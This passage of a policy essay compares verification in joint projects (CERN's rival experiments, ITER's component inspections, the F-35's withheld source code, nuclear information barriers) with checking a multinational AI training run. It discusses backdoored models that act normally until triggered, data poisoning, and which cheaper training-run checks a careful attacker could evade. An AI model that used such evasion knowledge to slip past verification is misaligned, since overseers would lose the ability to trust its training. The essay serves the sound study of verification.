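Suppose a frontier model costs $300 million to train. Repeating the run would cost about another $300 million if exact training were almost as fast as ordinary training, as DeepSeek reports, or $1.5 billion with Gensyn's overhead. Re-running 5% of the segments at ordinary speed would cost $15 million, and the memorisation tests about $4 million. Several governments and most large AI companies could pay for these cheaper checks, but they are the ones a careful attacker could evade. Even governments could not routinely repeat full training runs. Choi and colleagues point out that a state doing this for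 every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

A consortium could share the work. Because every segment starts from a saved checkpoint, ten members could each re-run 100 of the 1,000 segments at the same time, paying a tenth of the cost and finishing much sooner than the original run. If one member had planted something, it might be assigned the segment it had altered and report a false match. Giving every segment to two members would double the cost but would expose any member that acted alone, provided that the replay was exact. The project would also have to store the checkpoints. Open-1B's format uses about ten bytes per parameter, counting the running averages that the training program needs in order to resume. For a trillion-parameter model, 1,000 checkpoints would come to

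10 TB × 1,000 = 10,000 TB, or 10 petabytes,

which is a lot of storage but a small expense beside the training.

Chip access and secrecy may be bigger obstacles than money. A member may be unable to buy the kind of chip the host used, and a re-run on a different chip would only approximately match the original unless both chips did exactly the same arithmetic. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run a disputed segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together until the pieces were small enough for the verifier to handle. The verifier would still see the developer's data, code and weights, which a company or government might refuse to hand over. To address this, the paper proposes using a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to outside networks, but the two sides would first have to agree on who builds it.

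## CERN, ITER and the F-35: what members of joint projects can inspect

Governments that do not fully trust each other have built expensive machines together before. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs accelerators that its member states pay for jointly. ITER, under construction in southern France, is an experimental fusion reactor with seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with money from eight allies. In all three, the governments share the cost and have some say in decisions, but what they can inspect differs greatly.

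| Project | Who builds it | Who can see inside | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | The laboratory builds the accelerators, and international teams of scientists build the detectors | The scientists on each experiment, and later the public for much of the data | Rival experiments and other physicists |
| ITER | Manufacturers hired by the members make most of the parts, and ITER assembles them | ITER's staff and the agency of the member supplying the part | Suppliers, the members' agencies, ITER and the French nuclear regulator |
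| F-35 | The American company Lockheed Martin, with subcontractors in partner countries | The US government and its contractors | Mainly the US government |

### CERN's rules and its rival experiments

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars CERN from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Each member state sends up to two delegates to the governing Council and has one vote. The Council decides most questions by simple majority, but the budget, new programmes and the choice of a director-general need a two-thirds majority. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

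These rules make it hard for one state to take charge of CERN openly. They offer less protection against a state acting in secret, because the delegates vote on programmes and accounts but do not examine equipment. The articles on membership, the Council and the staff give no member a right to inspect anything, and a member may withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that the voting system stops any member from abusing its position, and mentions that the Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. The suspension was a response to the invasion of Ukraine, which was public, so it does not show that the Council can detect secret abuse. Hoos and Irgens, two researchers who want Europe to create a "CERN for AI", list six reasons for the laboratory's success, and inspection is not among them.

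What protects CERN's results is mostly the way physicists work. In July 2012 two teams, ATLAS and CMS, separately announced a new particle that turned out to be the Higgs boson. Each team had about 3,000 scientists, many of them from countries outside CERN such as the United States. The detectors stood at different points on the same underground ring and used different arrangements of magnets. In their first papers, ATLAS put the particle's mass at 126.0 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), with an uncertainty of about 0.57, and CMS put it at 125.3, with an uncertainty of about 0.64. If the two errors were independent, the typical difference between the measurements would be

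√(0.57² + 0.64²) ≈ 0.86 GeV

The actual difference was 0.7, so the two results agreed as well as anyone could expect. To fake the discovery, someone would have had to corrupt both detectors, or both analyses, in matching ways, just as an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to defeat Wheeler's method.

The two teams were only partly independent, though. They used the same beams, the same theory and some of the same simulation software, and a fault in any of these could have misled both. Chance can also produce the same false signal in both teams' data. In December 2015 both reported a slight surplus of photon pairs at around 750 GeV, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it. The surplus disappeared when the teams collected more data in 2016.

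Outsiders can check some of this work. In 2020 the main experiments at CERN's largest collider agreed to release their data in a form suitable for research, starting about five years after collecting it. They do not release the raw detector data, which is enormous and hard to interpret. Automatic filters also discard nearly everything the detectors register. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and the filters have typically kept about 1,000 of these events each second, or one in 40,000. Outsiders who use the data have to trust those filters, because a physicist who wants to check them has to join the experiment.

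### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

An error in 2011 shows how much publication and a second experiment can do. CERN was sending neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, about 730 kilometres away. In September the team running a detector there called OPERA reported that they were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) too early. Light would need

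730 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 2.43 milliseconds

for the journey, so the neutrinos appeared to be travelling about 0.0025% faster than light, which physics since Einstein has treated as impossible. They would have finished the race 18 metres ahead.

The OPERA team had timed some 16,000 neutrinos, and the odds against a chance result of this size were around a billion to one. But those odds covered only random errors, not a fault that would shift every measurement in the same direction. Some members left their names off the paper, and the team published its method and asked other physicists to look for a mistake.

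Within days, the theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos travelling faster than light would lose much of their energy on the way. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, recorded the same beam and found no such loss. OPERA repeated its measurement with much shorter pulses from CERN, to rule out one suspected source of error, and again found the neutrinos about 60 nanoseconds early. But the repeat used the same clock and cables, so it reproduced any fault in them.

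OPERA's physicists found the cause that winter. An optical fibre carrying the time signal to the detector's clock was not fully screwed in. This delayed the signal and made the neutrinos look about 73 nanoseconds early. The clock also ran slightly fast, which made them look about 15 nanoseconds late. Together the faults account for

73 − 15 = 58 nanoseconds,

almost the whole effect. In March 2012 ICARUS published its own timing, made with separate equipment, and its neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light to within the error of the measurement. Later that spring four detectors at Gran Sasso, including a corrected OPERA, timed a new set of pulses and agreed.

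Outsiders could show that OPERA's result was probably wrong, but only people with access to the equipment could find the loose connector. Those people also wanted to find it, whereas a team hiding something would not have published its doubts or checked its cables so patiently. OPERA's claim attracted scrutiny because it was astonishing, but a model with a well-made backdoor gives ordinary results until somebody uses the backdoor.

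### How ITER checks parts from seven members

ITER's members contribute mainly by delivering components. Creamer Media's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor project, France* lists the 2022 cost shares as 45.6% for the European Union and 9.1% for each of the other six members, in a project then valued at €23.6 billion. Each member has a domestic agency that hires manufacturers and hands over the finished parts, so an error in one country's factory can hold up the whole reactor.

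Under ITER's procedure, checking starts with a manufacturing and inspection plan, in which the supplier lists the steps of its work. The supplier sends the plan to its domestic agency, which marks the steps where it wants to intervene. The agency then passes the plan to ITER, which marks its own. For some equipment, an independent inspection body also marks steps. For the divertor, a component at the bottom of the reactor that must withstand intense heat, ITER's staff witness critical operations and review the manufacturer's documents.

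This puts ITER staff inside a member's factories. The procedure has no step at which one member's agency examines a part that another member is making, although ITER's staff come from all the members. The 2006 treaty that set up the project gives every member the right to use technology developed for ITER when doing publicly funded fusion research. It gives weaker rights to confidential know-how that a company had before it won the contract. A member can therefore learn a great deal about how the reactor works without seeing every detail of how another member made a part.

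ITER members do learn from each other's problems, though slowly. A notice in TED, the EU's journal of public contracts, records a change to a European manufacturer's contract to limit distortion from welding. The French nuclear regulator had asked for extra measures, and the change drew on problems with the Korean parts.

That regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), provides the most independent check. The treaty requires ITER to obey the host country's nuclear safety laws. ASN can demand original documents, make ITER wait for permission before an important stage of assembly, and visit unannounced. ASN's *ITER* (2014) describes an inspection abroad, at an Italian plant in December 2013, after which ASN told ITER to supervise its chain of subcontractors better.

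Even ASN, the French nuclear regulator, had trouble getting information from ITER. In July 2021 its inspectors asked for records of design changes that affected protection against radiation. According to ASN (2021), ITER did not provide them all during the visit, then sent only extracts despite reminders, and sent the documents themselves on the day ASN signed its letter of complaint. Huawei similarly sent Britain's inspectors only part of its code. But ASN could cite the article of law that entitled it to the originals.

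### Cracked pipes and misshapen sectors

ITER has found serious defects in two of its main components. The first is the vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel. Korea makes four of its nine sectors and Europe makes five. Welding distorted the sectors during manufacture, so their edges no longer fitted the automatic machines that were to join them.

The second is the thermal shield, a layer of silver-plated panels between the vessel and the superconducting magnets, which have to stay at −269 °C. Pipes welded to the panels carry the coolant. The manufacturer cleaned the panels with hydrochloric acid before plating them, and traces of chlorine remained in tiny pockets near the welds. The chlorine corroded the stressed metal until it cracked.

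The dates below come from ASN's letters, ITER's *Key components to be repaired* and *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, a paper by Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and other ITER staff.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | ITER detects the first errors in the dimensions of the vessel's sectors |
| November or December 2021 (accounts differ) | Tests find leaks in part of a thermal shield delivered in 2020 |
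| May 2022 | ITER lowers the first assembled module into the reactor pit |
| July 2022 | Laboratory examination confirms corrosion cracks in the leaking pipes |
| September 2022 | Shallower cracks turn up in other pipes, and ITER stops assembling modules |
| September 2024 | Assembly resumes with repaired parts |
| April and June 2025 | The first two repaired modules go into the pit |

The leaks were all in about one kilometre of pipe, while some 23 kilometres elsewhere had none. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, still decided to assume that the problem was widespread, because nobody would be able to reach the pipes once the reactor was complete. ITER lifted the finished module back out of the pit and took it apart.

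Noh and colleagues estimated the delay at about three years. Barabaschi said only that the effects on schedule and cost would "not be insignificant". In 2024 ITER estimated its extra costs at about €5 billion and moved the start of research to 2034, but the pandemic and other difficulties contributed to these changes as well as the two defects.

The vessel's defects reflect worse on the checking than the shield's do, because people had known about them for so long. When ASN returned in February 2022, it found that ITER had started analysing the causes late and had not yet implemented any preventive measures, though factories in Korea and Europe were still making sectors. ASN (2022) called the handling of such problems a failing of safety culture. In its report for 2021, ASN also noted that ITER had not told it about faults in the sectors' welds and weld inspections. The problem was more a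 failure to act on measurements and report them than a failure to make them.

Another fault was found by accident when some shield panels that ITER had shipped back to the supplier for repair developed spots of corrosion after standing in humid air at a port. Noh and colleagues report that the silver plating was only a few micrometres thick, although the specification required more than five. ITER removed the silver and polished the steel underneath, which should insulate almost as well.

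### Whether the checks would catch sabotage

None of this points to sabotage. ITER attributes the cracks to a weakness in the design of the pipe attachment, and welding commonly causes distortion. "There is no scandal here," Barabaschi says in ITER's *Component repair*. But the same checks would also have to catch defects that a member introduced deliberately, whether to make the reactor fail or to control when it failed.

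Measuring a part reveals errors in its shape, whatever the maker's motive. If a scan shows that a sector is several millimetres out of shape, ITER repairs it. This may be enough for a reactor, since the members mainly want it to work.

A saboteur, however, would know which properties the inspectors measure and could put a flaw in something else. Such a flaw might resemble the chlorine, which was invisible under the plating, did its damage slowly and might well have escaped a leak test soon after manufacture. If somebody had left the chlorine there on purpose, the investigators would have seen the same cracks and residue, and would probably have blamed the design. Britain's inspectors likewise could not tell from Huawei's code whether its flaws were deliberate.

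Some people at ITER's suppliers have deceived the inspectors. ASN's letter of July 2021 mentions forged welders' qualification certificates, discovered after ASN had issued an alert. In 2023 ITER's management itself reported forged certificates, and ASN asked how widespread the falsification was. The most likely motive is to get work without the proper qualifications, but the forgeries show that false paperwork can pass through several layers of checking. In another case from 2021, ITER found that a contractor had recorded a weld as sound although an X-ray had shown a defect. The contractor said it was a copying error, and ASN asked for a fuller analysis.

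ASN has pressed ITER to guard against this kind of fraud. One precaution is a seal that ties each X-ray to the weld it shows, so that a supplier cannot submit an X-ray of a better weld. ASN raised this during an unannounced inspection in October 2021, and in February 2022 ITER was still working out whether its suppliers' various systems gave equivalent protection. Fingerprints of a training run's checkpoints serve the same purpose and share the seal's limitation, which is that it provides no information about welds that nobody examined. ASN's successor, ASNR (2026), was still inspecting ITER's handling of deviations in July 2026.

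### Who holds the F-35's source code

The F-35's partners wanted a weapon, and the United States had strong reasons to protect the technology in it. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *The phases of the JSF programme*, memorandums of understanding between the partners' defence ministries govern each phase of the programme. The F-35 Joint Program Office carries out the agreement on production and maintenance, and also represents the US government. The other partners therefore depend for information on an office that answers to the US government.

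Britain had the best claim to see the software. It contributed about $2 billion to development and was the only partner at the highest level of participation, and the British company BAE Systems was the largest subcontractor. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Americans still refused to hand over the source code, and how the dispute reached the president and the prime minister. Some feared that Britain would leave. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* reports that in July 2006 the two sides signed a statement of principles meant to give Britain "operational sovereignty" over its aircraft, roughly the ability to use them without asking permission.

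In November 2009 the American official in charge of the F-35 programme's international affairs told Reuters that the United States would not share the sensitive code with any other country. An American facility would write and distribute the upgrades. Britain's defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of getting the rest. Moore and colleagues thought other countries would draw conclusions from how the United States treated its closest ally.

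The partners had more success restricting what the Americans could see. The F-35's logistics network, ALIS, handled mission planning, repairs and orders for spare parts, and it sent data to the United States that could reveal when and where a country was flying. According to Pentagon documents cited in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (Insinna, 2019), at least two countries threatened to leave or to stop sending data. The head of the programme, Vice Admiral Mat Winter, said nobody had ever told him so. In August 2018, though, the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin $26 million to develop a system that let partners control more tightly what data left their networks. Some were using it by 2019, but it did not let them see the code they received.

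### Dependence and the alleged kill switch

After President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine in March 2025, newspapers in several European countries asked whether Washington could remotely disable their countries' F-35s. The idea of a "kill switch" was older, and Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* traces it to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media. The idea still had political effects, and Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) reports that Portugal and Canada were reconsidering their choice of fighter, though Canada had a contract for its first 16 F-35s and said it was not cancelling.

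A hidden switch would be a backdoor, whereas everyone involved knows that the partners depend on American support. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* describes this dependence. Many electronic components are sealed, and their owners have to send them to designated facilities for repair. The files that help an F-35 avoid enemy air defences depend on work done in the United States. Eleven countries pay the whole cost of an American unit that programs and tests these files for them, yet US policy does not let them run independent tests outside the continental United States.

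If Washington cut off support, F-35s would gradually become less useful rather than stop working at once. Stacie Pettyjohn, of the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that without software updates the aircraft could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down, and that without spare parts they would not fly for long. Even with full support, parts are scarce. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) that the share of time in which American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions had fallen from 67% to 44% in four years, and it listed a lack of spares among the problems. The Pentagon also struggles to track the parts it owns, according to Peck's *Pentagon can’t track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds* (2026), so a buyer worried about tampered parts could not rely on its records.

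The United States has already used this leverage openly. In 2019, with the support of other partners, it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly for buying Russian air-defence missiles. Turkey was one of the eight countries that had paid for the jet's development, but it did not receive the jets and equipment it had bought.

There is no public evidence that the switch exists. The programme office flatly denied it. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that remote control was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics. Lockheed Martin then referred journalists to the Belgian and Swiss statements. These denials are probably true, but they are weak evidence. The programme office would have to deny a switch whether or not one existed. If the 2009 policy still applied, Lockheed Martin was citing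 Belgian and Swiss officials who had not read the source code and knew less about the software than it did.

There are better reasons to doubt that a switch exists. American forces fly more than 800 F-35s, and an enemy who discovered how to disable the exported aircraft might be able to disable the American ones too, much as intruders took over the weakness in Juniper's firewalls. Discovery of a switch would also ruin the aircraft's sales. And since the United States can eventually ground a fleet by withholding parts and data, a switch would add only speed and deniability. Those could matter in a war, so these reasons make a switch less likely but don't rule one out. The partners could not rule one out by inspecting a single aircraft either, because the next software update might add it.

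Dependence is easier to manage than a hidden switch because a government can plan for it. It can stock spare parts, buy a second type of aircraft or build leverage of its own. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer quoted by TWZ, pointed out that American defence programmes also rely on British industry, and that BAE earned 42% of its revenue in the United States. Justin Bronk, of the think tank RUSI, thought that a country relying on American targeting, communications and munitions had bigger worries than the F-35's data files. A government can stock parts, diversify its aircraft and build leverage without reading the code, but these measures would not protect it against a switch it did not know about.

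### Membership and access

Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway are founding members of CERN and also helped to pay for the F-35. Their scientists can join CERN's experiments, take the detectors apart and publish what they find, but their air forces can't read the software in their own F-35s. Funding and a say in decisions can't explain the difference, because the five governments had both in each project. CERN's convention required it to publish its results, while the F-35 agreements left the code with the Americans.

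Israel bought the F-35 as a customer and was not one of the eight partners, but it won more control over its aircraft than any of them. According to TWZ, it is the only operator to have negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside the American logistics network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance independently. A country joining a project as a partner is best placed to bargain before it pays, while it can still refuse to join.

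CERN could be open partly because its members have little to gain from cheating each other. A collider can't be used to spy or fight a war. A state that secretly controlled one might produce a false result about a particle, but a rival experiment would probably contradict it. CERN's methods have therefore had to deal with accidents such as loose cables, and hardly ever with a government trying to deceive the others. A hidden override in a fighter jet would let one country decide whether its allies could go to war. An override in an AI model that writes the allies' software and analyses their intelligence could be even more valuable, so the F-35 is a better guide than CERN to how the host of a multinational AI project might behave.

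## Nuclear inspections: equipment that both sides must trust

A nuclear inspector may have to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead without seeing inside. Otherwise, a country that promised to dismantle 100 warheads could dismantle 100 dummies and hide the real ones. A detector outside the container can pick up gamma rays and neutrons from a warhead's radioactive material. But a full set of readings could also show how much plutonium or uranium is inside and how it is arranged, which every nuclear-armed state keeps secret. If the inspector's country has no nuclear weapons, sharing such details would also breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

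Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by dealing with missiles and bombers instead of warheads. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an arms control agreement with another state. Knowledge about measuring warheads for this purpose comes from research projects and exercises.

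### A measurement reduced to pass or fail

Researchers have worked on one solution, the information barrier, since the late 1980s. A detector sends its readings to a computer in a sealed box. The computer compares them with criteria that both sides have agreed on and shows only "pass" or "fail".

Both sides must trust the measuring device, but they have different worries about it, which Kütt and Glaser (2019) describe in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. The host, which owns the warheads, fears that the device will store or leak the readings. The inspector fears that it contains a backdoor, a hidden switch that would let the host make a dummy warhead pass inspection.

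In arms control, authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment works as declared and that nobody has tampered with it. Certification is the host's check that the equipment is safe to use near a warhead and reveals no secrets. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, uses much the same definitions in a joint report with Britain.

Each check can undermine the other. If the host takes the box away to certify it, the inspector has reason to wonder what happened to it there. After the measurement, the inspector would like to take the box home and dismantle it, but the host won't want to let it go because it has processed secret readings.

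The box can use either of two tests. The attribute test checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The template test compares the object with a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. The second test is harder to fool with a lump of the right metal, but it requires storing secret readings from the reference object.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002. The two countries had plutonium from weapons they no longer needed, and wanted the IAEA to monitor it permanently while much of it was still in secret shapes. *The Trilateral Initiative* is an insider's account by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout.

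The participants first looked for a measurement method that would reveal no secrets even if inspectors saw all the readings. They found none, so they chose to measure attributes behind an information barrier. The box would check whether plutonium was present, whether it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (as weapons plutonium in both countries did), and whether its mass was above an agreed minimum.

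A pass would have shown that a container held a substantial amount of weapons-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from a warhead. The three parties had decided not to try to establish that because they thought identifying particular warheads would create far greater security problems.

The parties did not settle how to check the equipment. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Shea said the difficulty was how one party could authenticate a device without making it less credible to the others. If the IAEA built the devices, the two governments would want to review them, which might take 18 months. The parties preferred to have the governments build several copies. The IAEA would then take some away to examine and put the rest under seal.

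The working group's final report found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such inspections. Shea blames the project's end on the new Bush and Putin administrations, which were less interested in it. But the report's finding was somewhat optimistic, because no inspector had yet had to rely on one of these devices in a real dispute. One American prototype used four computers to collect readings and a fifth to combine them, and a later version ran on Windows XP, which has far more code than an inspector could check line by line.

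### A device designed by Britain and Norway

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to build an information barrier together, the first time a nuclear-armed state had tried this with a non-nuclear one. Scientists in nuclear-armed states had developed most earlier devices, and other countries had little reason to trust the results. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) argues for designing the device jointly because the inspector sees only a green or a red light, so both sides need to know how the device decides which one to show.

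Each country built a prototype from the shared design, using ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then take the removed one away to examine. Afterwards, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. This partly resolves the conflict between the two checks by confining the secrets to one module that the inspectors never get back.

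The first version detected cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes how the team tried a later version on real plutonium in Scotland. That version tested whether a high enough proportion of a sample was plutonium-239. The team also wrote the software twice to see which program would be easier to authenticate, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. Ada is easier to read, but an inspector who relies on the Ada source must also trust the compiler, as Thompson warned.

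The two governments planned to publish the design so that others could build on it, and Kütt and Glaser report that the software and circuit diagrams are freely available. The governments could publish it with little risk because the secrets are in the warhead, not the device, whereas an AI developer that published its data filters would help attackers poison its data. But a published design doesn't prove that the device used in an inspection follows it, and in 2015 the two governments still called their device a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

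They had tried an early version in 2009, in an exercise at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The countries swapped roles to avoid giving away real secrets and to see the problem from the other side. Norway played "Torland", which was dismantling an "Odin" bomb, and Britain played "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons and came to watch.

The British inspectors used the device four times and got a green light each time. They also made their own tamper-proof seals by mixing glitter into glue. The glitter set in a random pattern that the host could not copy in advance, so the inspectors could photograph a seal and later check that nobody had replaced it. But Torland supplied all the equipment used in the high-security area, and the teams only pretended to authenticate and certify it.

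Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations, yet none of the checks could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. The researchers call this the initialisation problem. Inspectors can follow a sealed container from room to room, but tracking it cannot show whether it already held a dummy when they first saw it.

In a second exercise, held in Britain in 2010, Norway played the inspectors. For security reasons, the host refused to explain how its warhead containers were built, so the Norwegians could not judge how well the seals or the radiation detector would work, or whether the host could fool them.

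The 2015 paper distinguishes confidence, which rests on evidence, from trust, which rests on beliefs about the other side's intentions. In the 2009 exercise, the two teams became friendlier as the days passed, which made the work easier. The paper warns that inspectors may mistake this growing trust for confidence in the process. Jia Tan's collaborators on xz had a lot of trust without good evidence about who Jia Tan was.

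### Two allies disagree about checking the equipment

The United States and Britain had an easier task because a 1958 agreement allows them to share secrets about nuclear weapons. In one joint exercise in 2008, a physicist from an American weapons laboratory did the job of an automatic information barrier by hand, which works only when both sides trust the physicist.

The United States and Britain held their most realistic exercise in 2010 and 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes the roles: the Americans played "Tachonia" and came to watch the dismantlement of a warhead belonging to "Avalonia", played by the British. The teams first spent months negotiating which equipment to use and how. The dismantlement took place in a working British nuclear facility, using a mock-up warhead with real nuclear material and imitation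 explosives.

The two sides disagreed over authentication, according to Hauck and Russell's account, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The inspectors had not expected to explain why they wanted to test a piece of equipment or why they had rejected one. The host expected an equal say, partly because a badly run test could lead to a false accusation of cheating. The host's questions "felt intrusive and controlling" to the inspectors. When the inspectors refused to answer, the host began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

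Both sides had reason to worry, because a dishonest host that knows every test in advance can tamper with the equipment in ways the tests will miss, while inspectors who explain nothing can reject good equipment to embarrass the host or delay the treaty. The two sides were close allies playing roles, so governments that really suspected each other would probably find this problem harder to solve.

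The National Nuclear Security Administration concluded that the exercise had highlighted an inherent conflict between certification and authentication. At a 2014 workshop, American and British experts discussed developing equipment jointly to get around this conflict, with both checks in mind from the start. The two countries were already building a doorway radiation monitor this way.

### A processor designed before anyone had a motive

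By 2019, Kütt and Glaser judged that thirty years of research had produced no viable information barrier. A viable device would have to satisfy a host enough to be used on real warheads and give an inspector high confidence in the result. They thought no device had ever met both conditions at once, because nobody could show that the electronics contained no hidden switches.

They proposed using very old electronics. Their prototype is built around an Apple IIe home computer, whose MOS 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Such a weak processor leaves little room to hide an elaborate trick. Its age also helps, because it is hard to believe that somebody in the 1970s planted a flaw that would defeat a warhead detector nobody had yet designed, and that the flaw then went unnoticed for over forty years. Designers of encryption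 standards start from the digits of π for a similar reason.

Inspectors could also compare the processor with a reconstruction of the 6502's whole circuit, which enthusiasts made from detailed photographs of the chip. Enthusiasts have also built a large working copy from separate transistors.

The prototype uses the template approach. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which should take two or three minutes in a real inspection, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. If *T* is the number in a group for the reference object and *M* the number for the object under inspection, the computer adds up

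(*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T*

over all the groups. Suppose for simplicity that there are three groups, with 500, 300 and 200 gamma rays in the template. A genuine object might give 510, 295 and 195, because radioactive decay is random. The total is then

100 ÷ 500 + 25 ÷ 300 + 25 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.4

A fake that gave 450, 300 and 250 would score

2,500 ÷ 500 + 0 + 2,500 ÷ 200 = 17.5

The two sides agree in advance on the score above which an object fails. In the real tests, the reference was a cobalt source, and the "fake" was the same source with a little radioactive caesium added. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores never overlapped.

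This shows that an old computer is powerful enough. It is harder for the inspector to confirm that the processor really is an old 6502, because a manufacturer still makes them and a host could put a modern chip in an old-looking case. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining the chip with an X-ray microscope or finding a way to confirm its age. The inspector must also check the software, which is only about 4,000 bytes, and two circuit boards that the researchers designed. One board contains a bought-in power supply, which they say could be replaced with simpler parts.

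### A detector with no computer in it

Kowitt and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, removed the computer. Their circuit has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors, each big enough to hold. An inspector can X-ray any of them or cut it open. An inspector can't check a modern chip this way because its millions of components are far too small for X-ray imaging to show.

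The method is to fire a pulse of neutrons at the object and time their arrival at a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons have less energy and arrive later. Uranium-235, the kind used in weapons, absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, so fewer of them arrive at the corresponding times. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in time windows agreed by both sides, and discards the rest before anything can record them. Raw signals from the detector, which might reveal secrets, pass through only 15 of the parts.

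In a test, the researchers compared a thin sheet of highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine weapon component, with a plate of depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. They counted neutrons in one window where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and in another where it doesn't, and divided the first count by the second. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, with an uncertainty of 0.016. The difference, measured against the combined uncertainty, is

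(0.482 − 0.372) ÷ √(0.008² + 0.016²) ≈ 6

so chance is a very unlikely explanation. This was a fairly easy comparison, because the two materials were at opposite extremes. The team has not yet tried the circuit on plutonium, or on a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape.

Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their method. Somebody could tamper with a resistor in the factory or swap one during shipping. The researchers leave governments to negotiate where the parts should come from, how many an inspector should destroy and how often the host should repeat the certification. Their check covers only the circuit board, so the detector, the cables, the high-voltage supply and the link to the neutron generator could all contain something undeclared. The team also used a digital oscilloscope to set the time windows, though they disconnected it before measuring.

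The table shows how much of the computing the designers have managed to remove.

| Device | What processes the readings | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| American prototype for the Trilateral Initiative | Five computers | Six attributes |
| Britain and Norway's device | One small modern processor | Cobalt at first, later the type of plutonium |
| Kütt and Glaser | A 1970s-design processor with 4,237 transistors | Match with a template |
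| Kowitt and colleagues | About 500 separate parts and no processor | Match with a reference object |

The last of these is simpler, but engineers have to adjust or rebuild its circuit to measure something else, whereas the others need only new software. However, inspectors worry about software because it is easy to change.

### Reference objects and random choice

The last two devices need a reference object, sometimes called a golden copy, that both sides accept as genuine. The usual suggestion is that the inspector picks a missile or bomber at random and takes a warhead from it. The host is unlikely to put dummies on weapons it relies on for its defence, and it can't prepare a particular warhead without knowing which one the inspector will choose. This is the most promising answer to the initialisation problem that Britain and Norway ran into.

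Random choice can protect the equipment too. In one scheme that Kowitt and colleagues adopt, the inspector supplies *n* copies of a device. The host takes all but two of them apart, and the two sides then use the remaining pair interchangeably. If the inspector had put spying equipment in two of the copies, the chance that exactly those two survived would be

2 ÷ [*n* × (*n* − 1)]

which is about 2% for ten copies. If only one of the ten was rigged, it would survive 20% of the time, though it might then behave differently from its partner. The scheme depends on the host recognising a rigged device when it takes one apart. If all ten contained the same flaw and the host couldn't recognise it, random choice would be no help.

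A third use of random choice removes the need for an information barrier. Zero-knowledge proofs, which some researchers hope to use on AI training runs, can also work with physical objects. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested a version that records neutrons without electronics. Their detectors contain a liquid in which passing neutrons leave bubbles that people can count.

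Suppose that an agreed dose of neutrons produces 1,200 bubbles in a detector with nothing in the way, and 500 when the reference warhead is in front of it. The figure of 500 is secret. So the host, in private, first gives the detector 700 bubbles. The inspector then places it behind the object under inspection. If the object is identical to the reference, the total is

700 + 500 = 1,200

The inspector sees about 1,200 bubbles in every detector, the same number an empty room would have produced, and learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to create 650 bubbles, the total is 1,350. Random variation is only about 35 either way, so the inspector can detect the fake.

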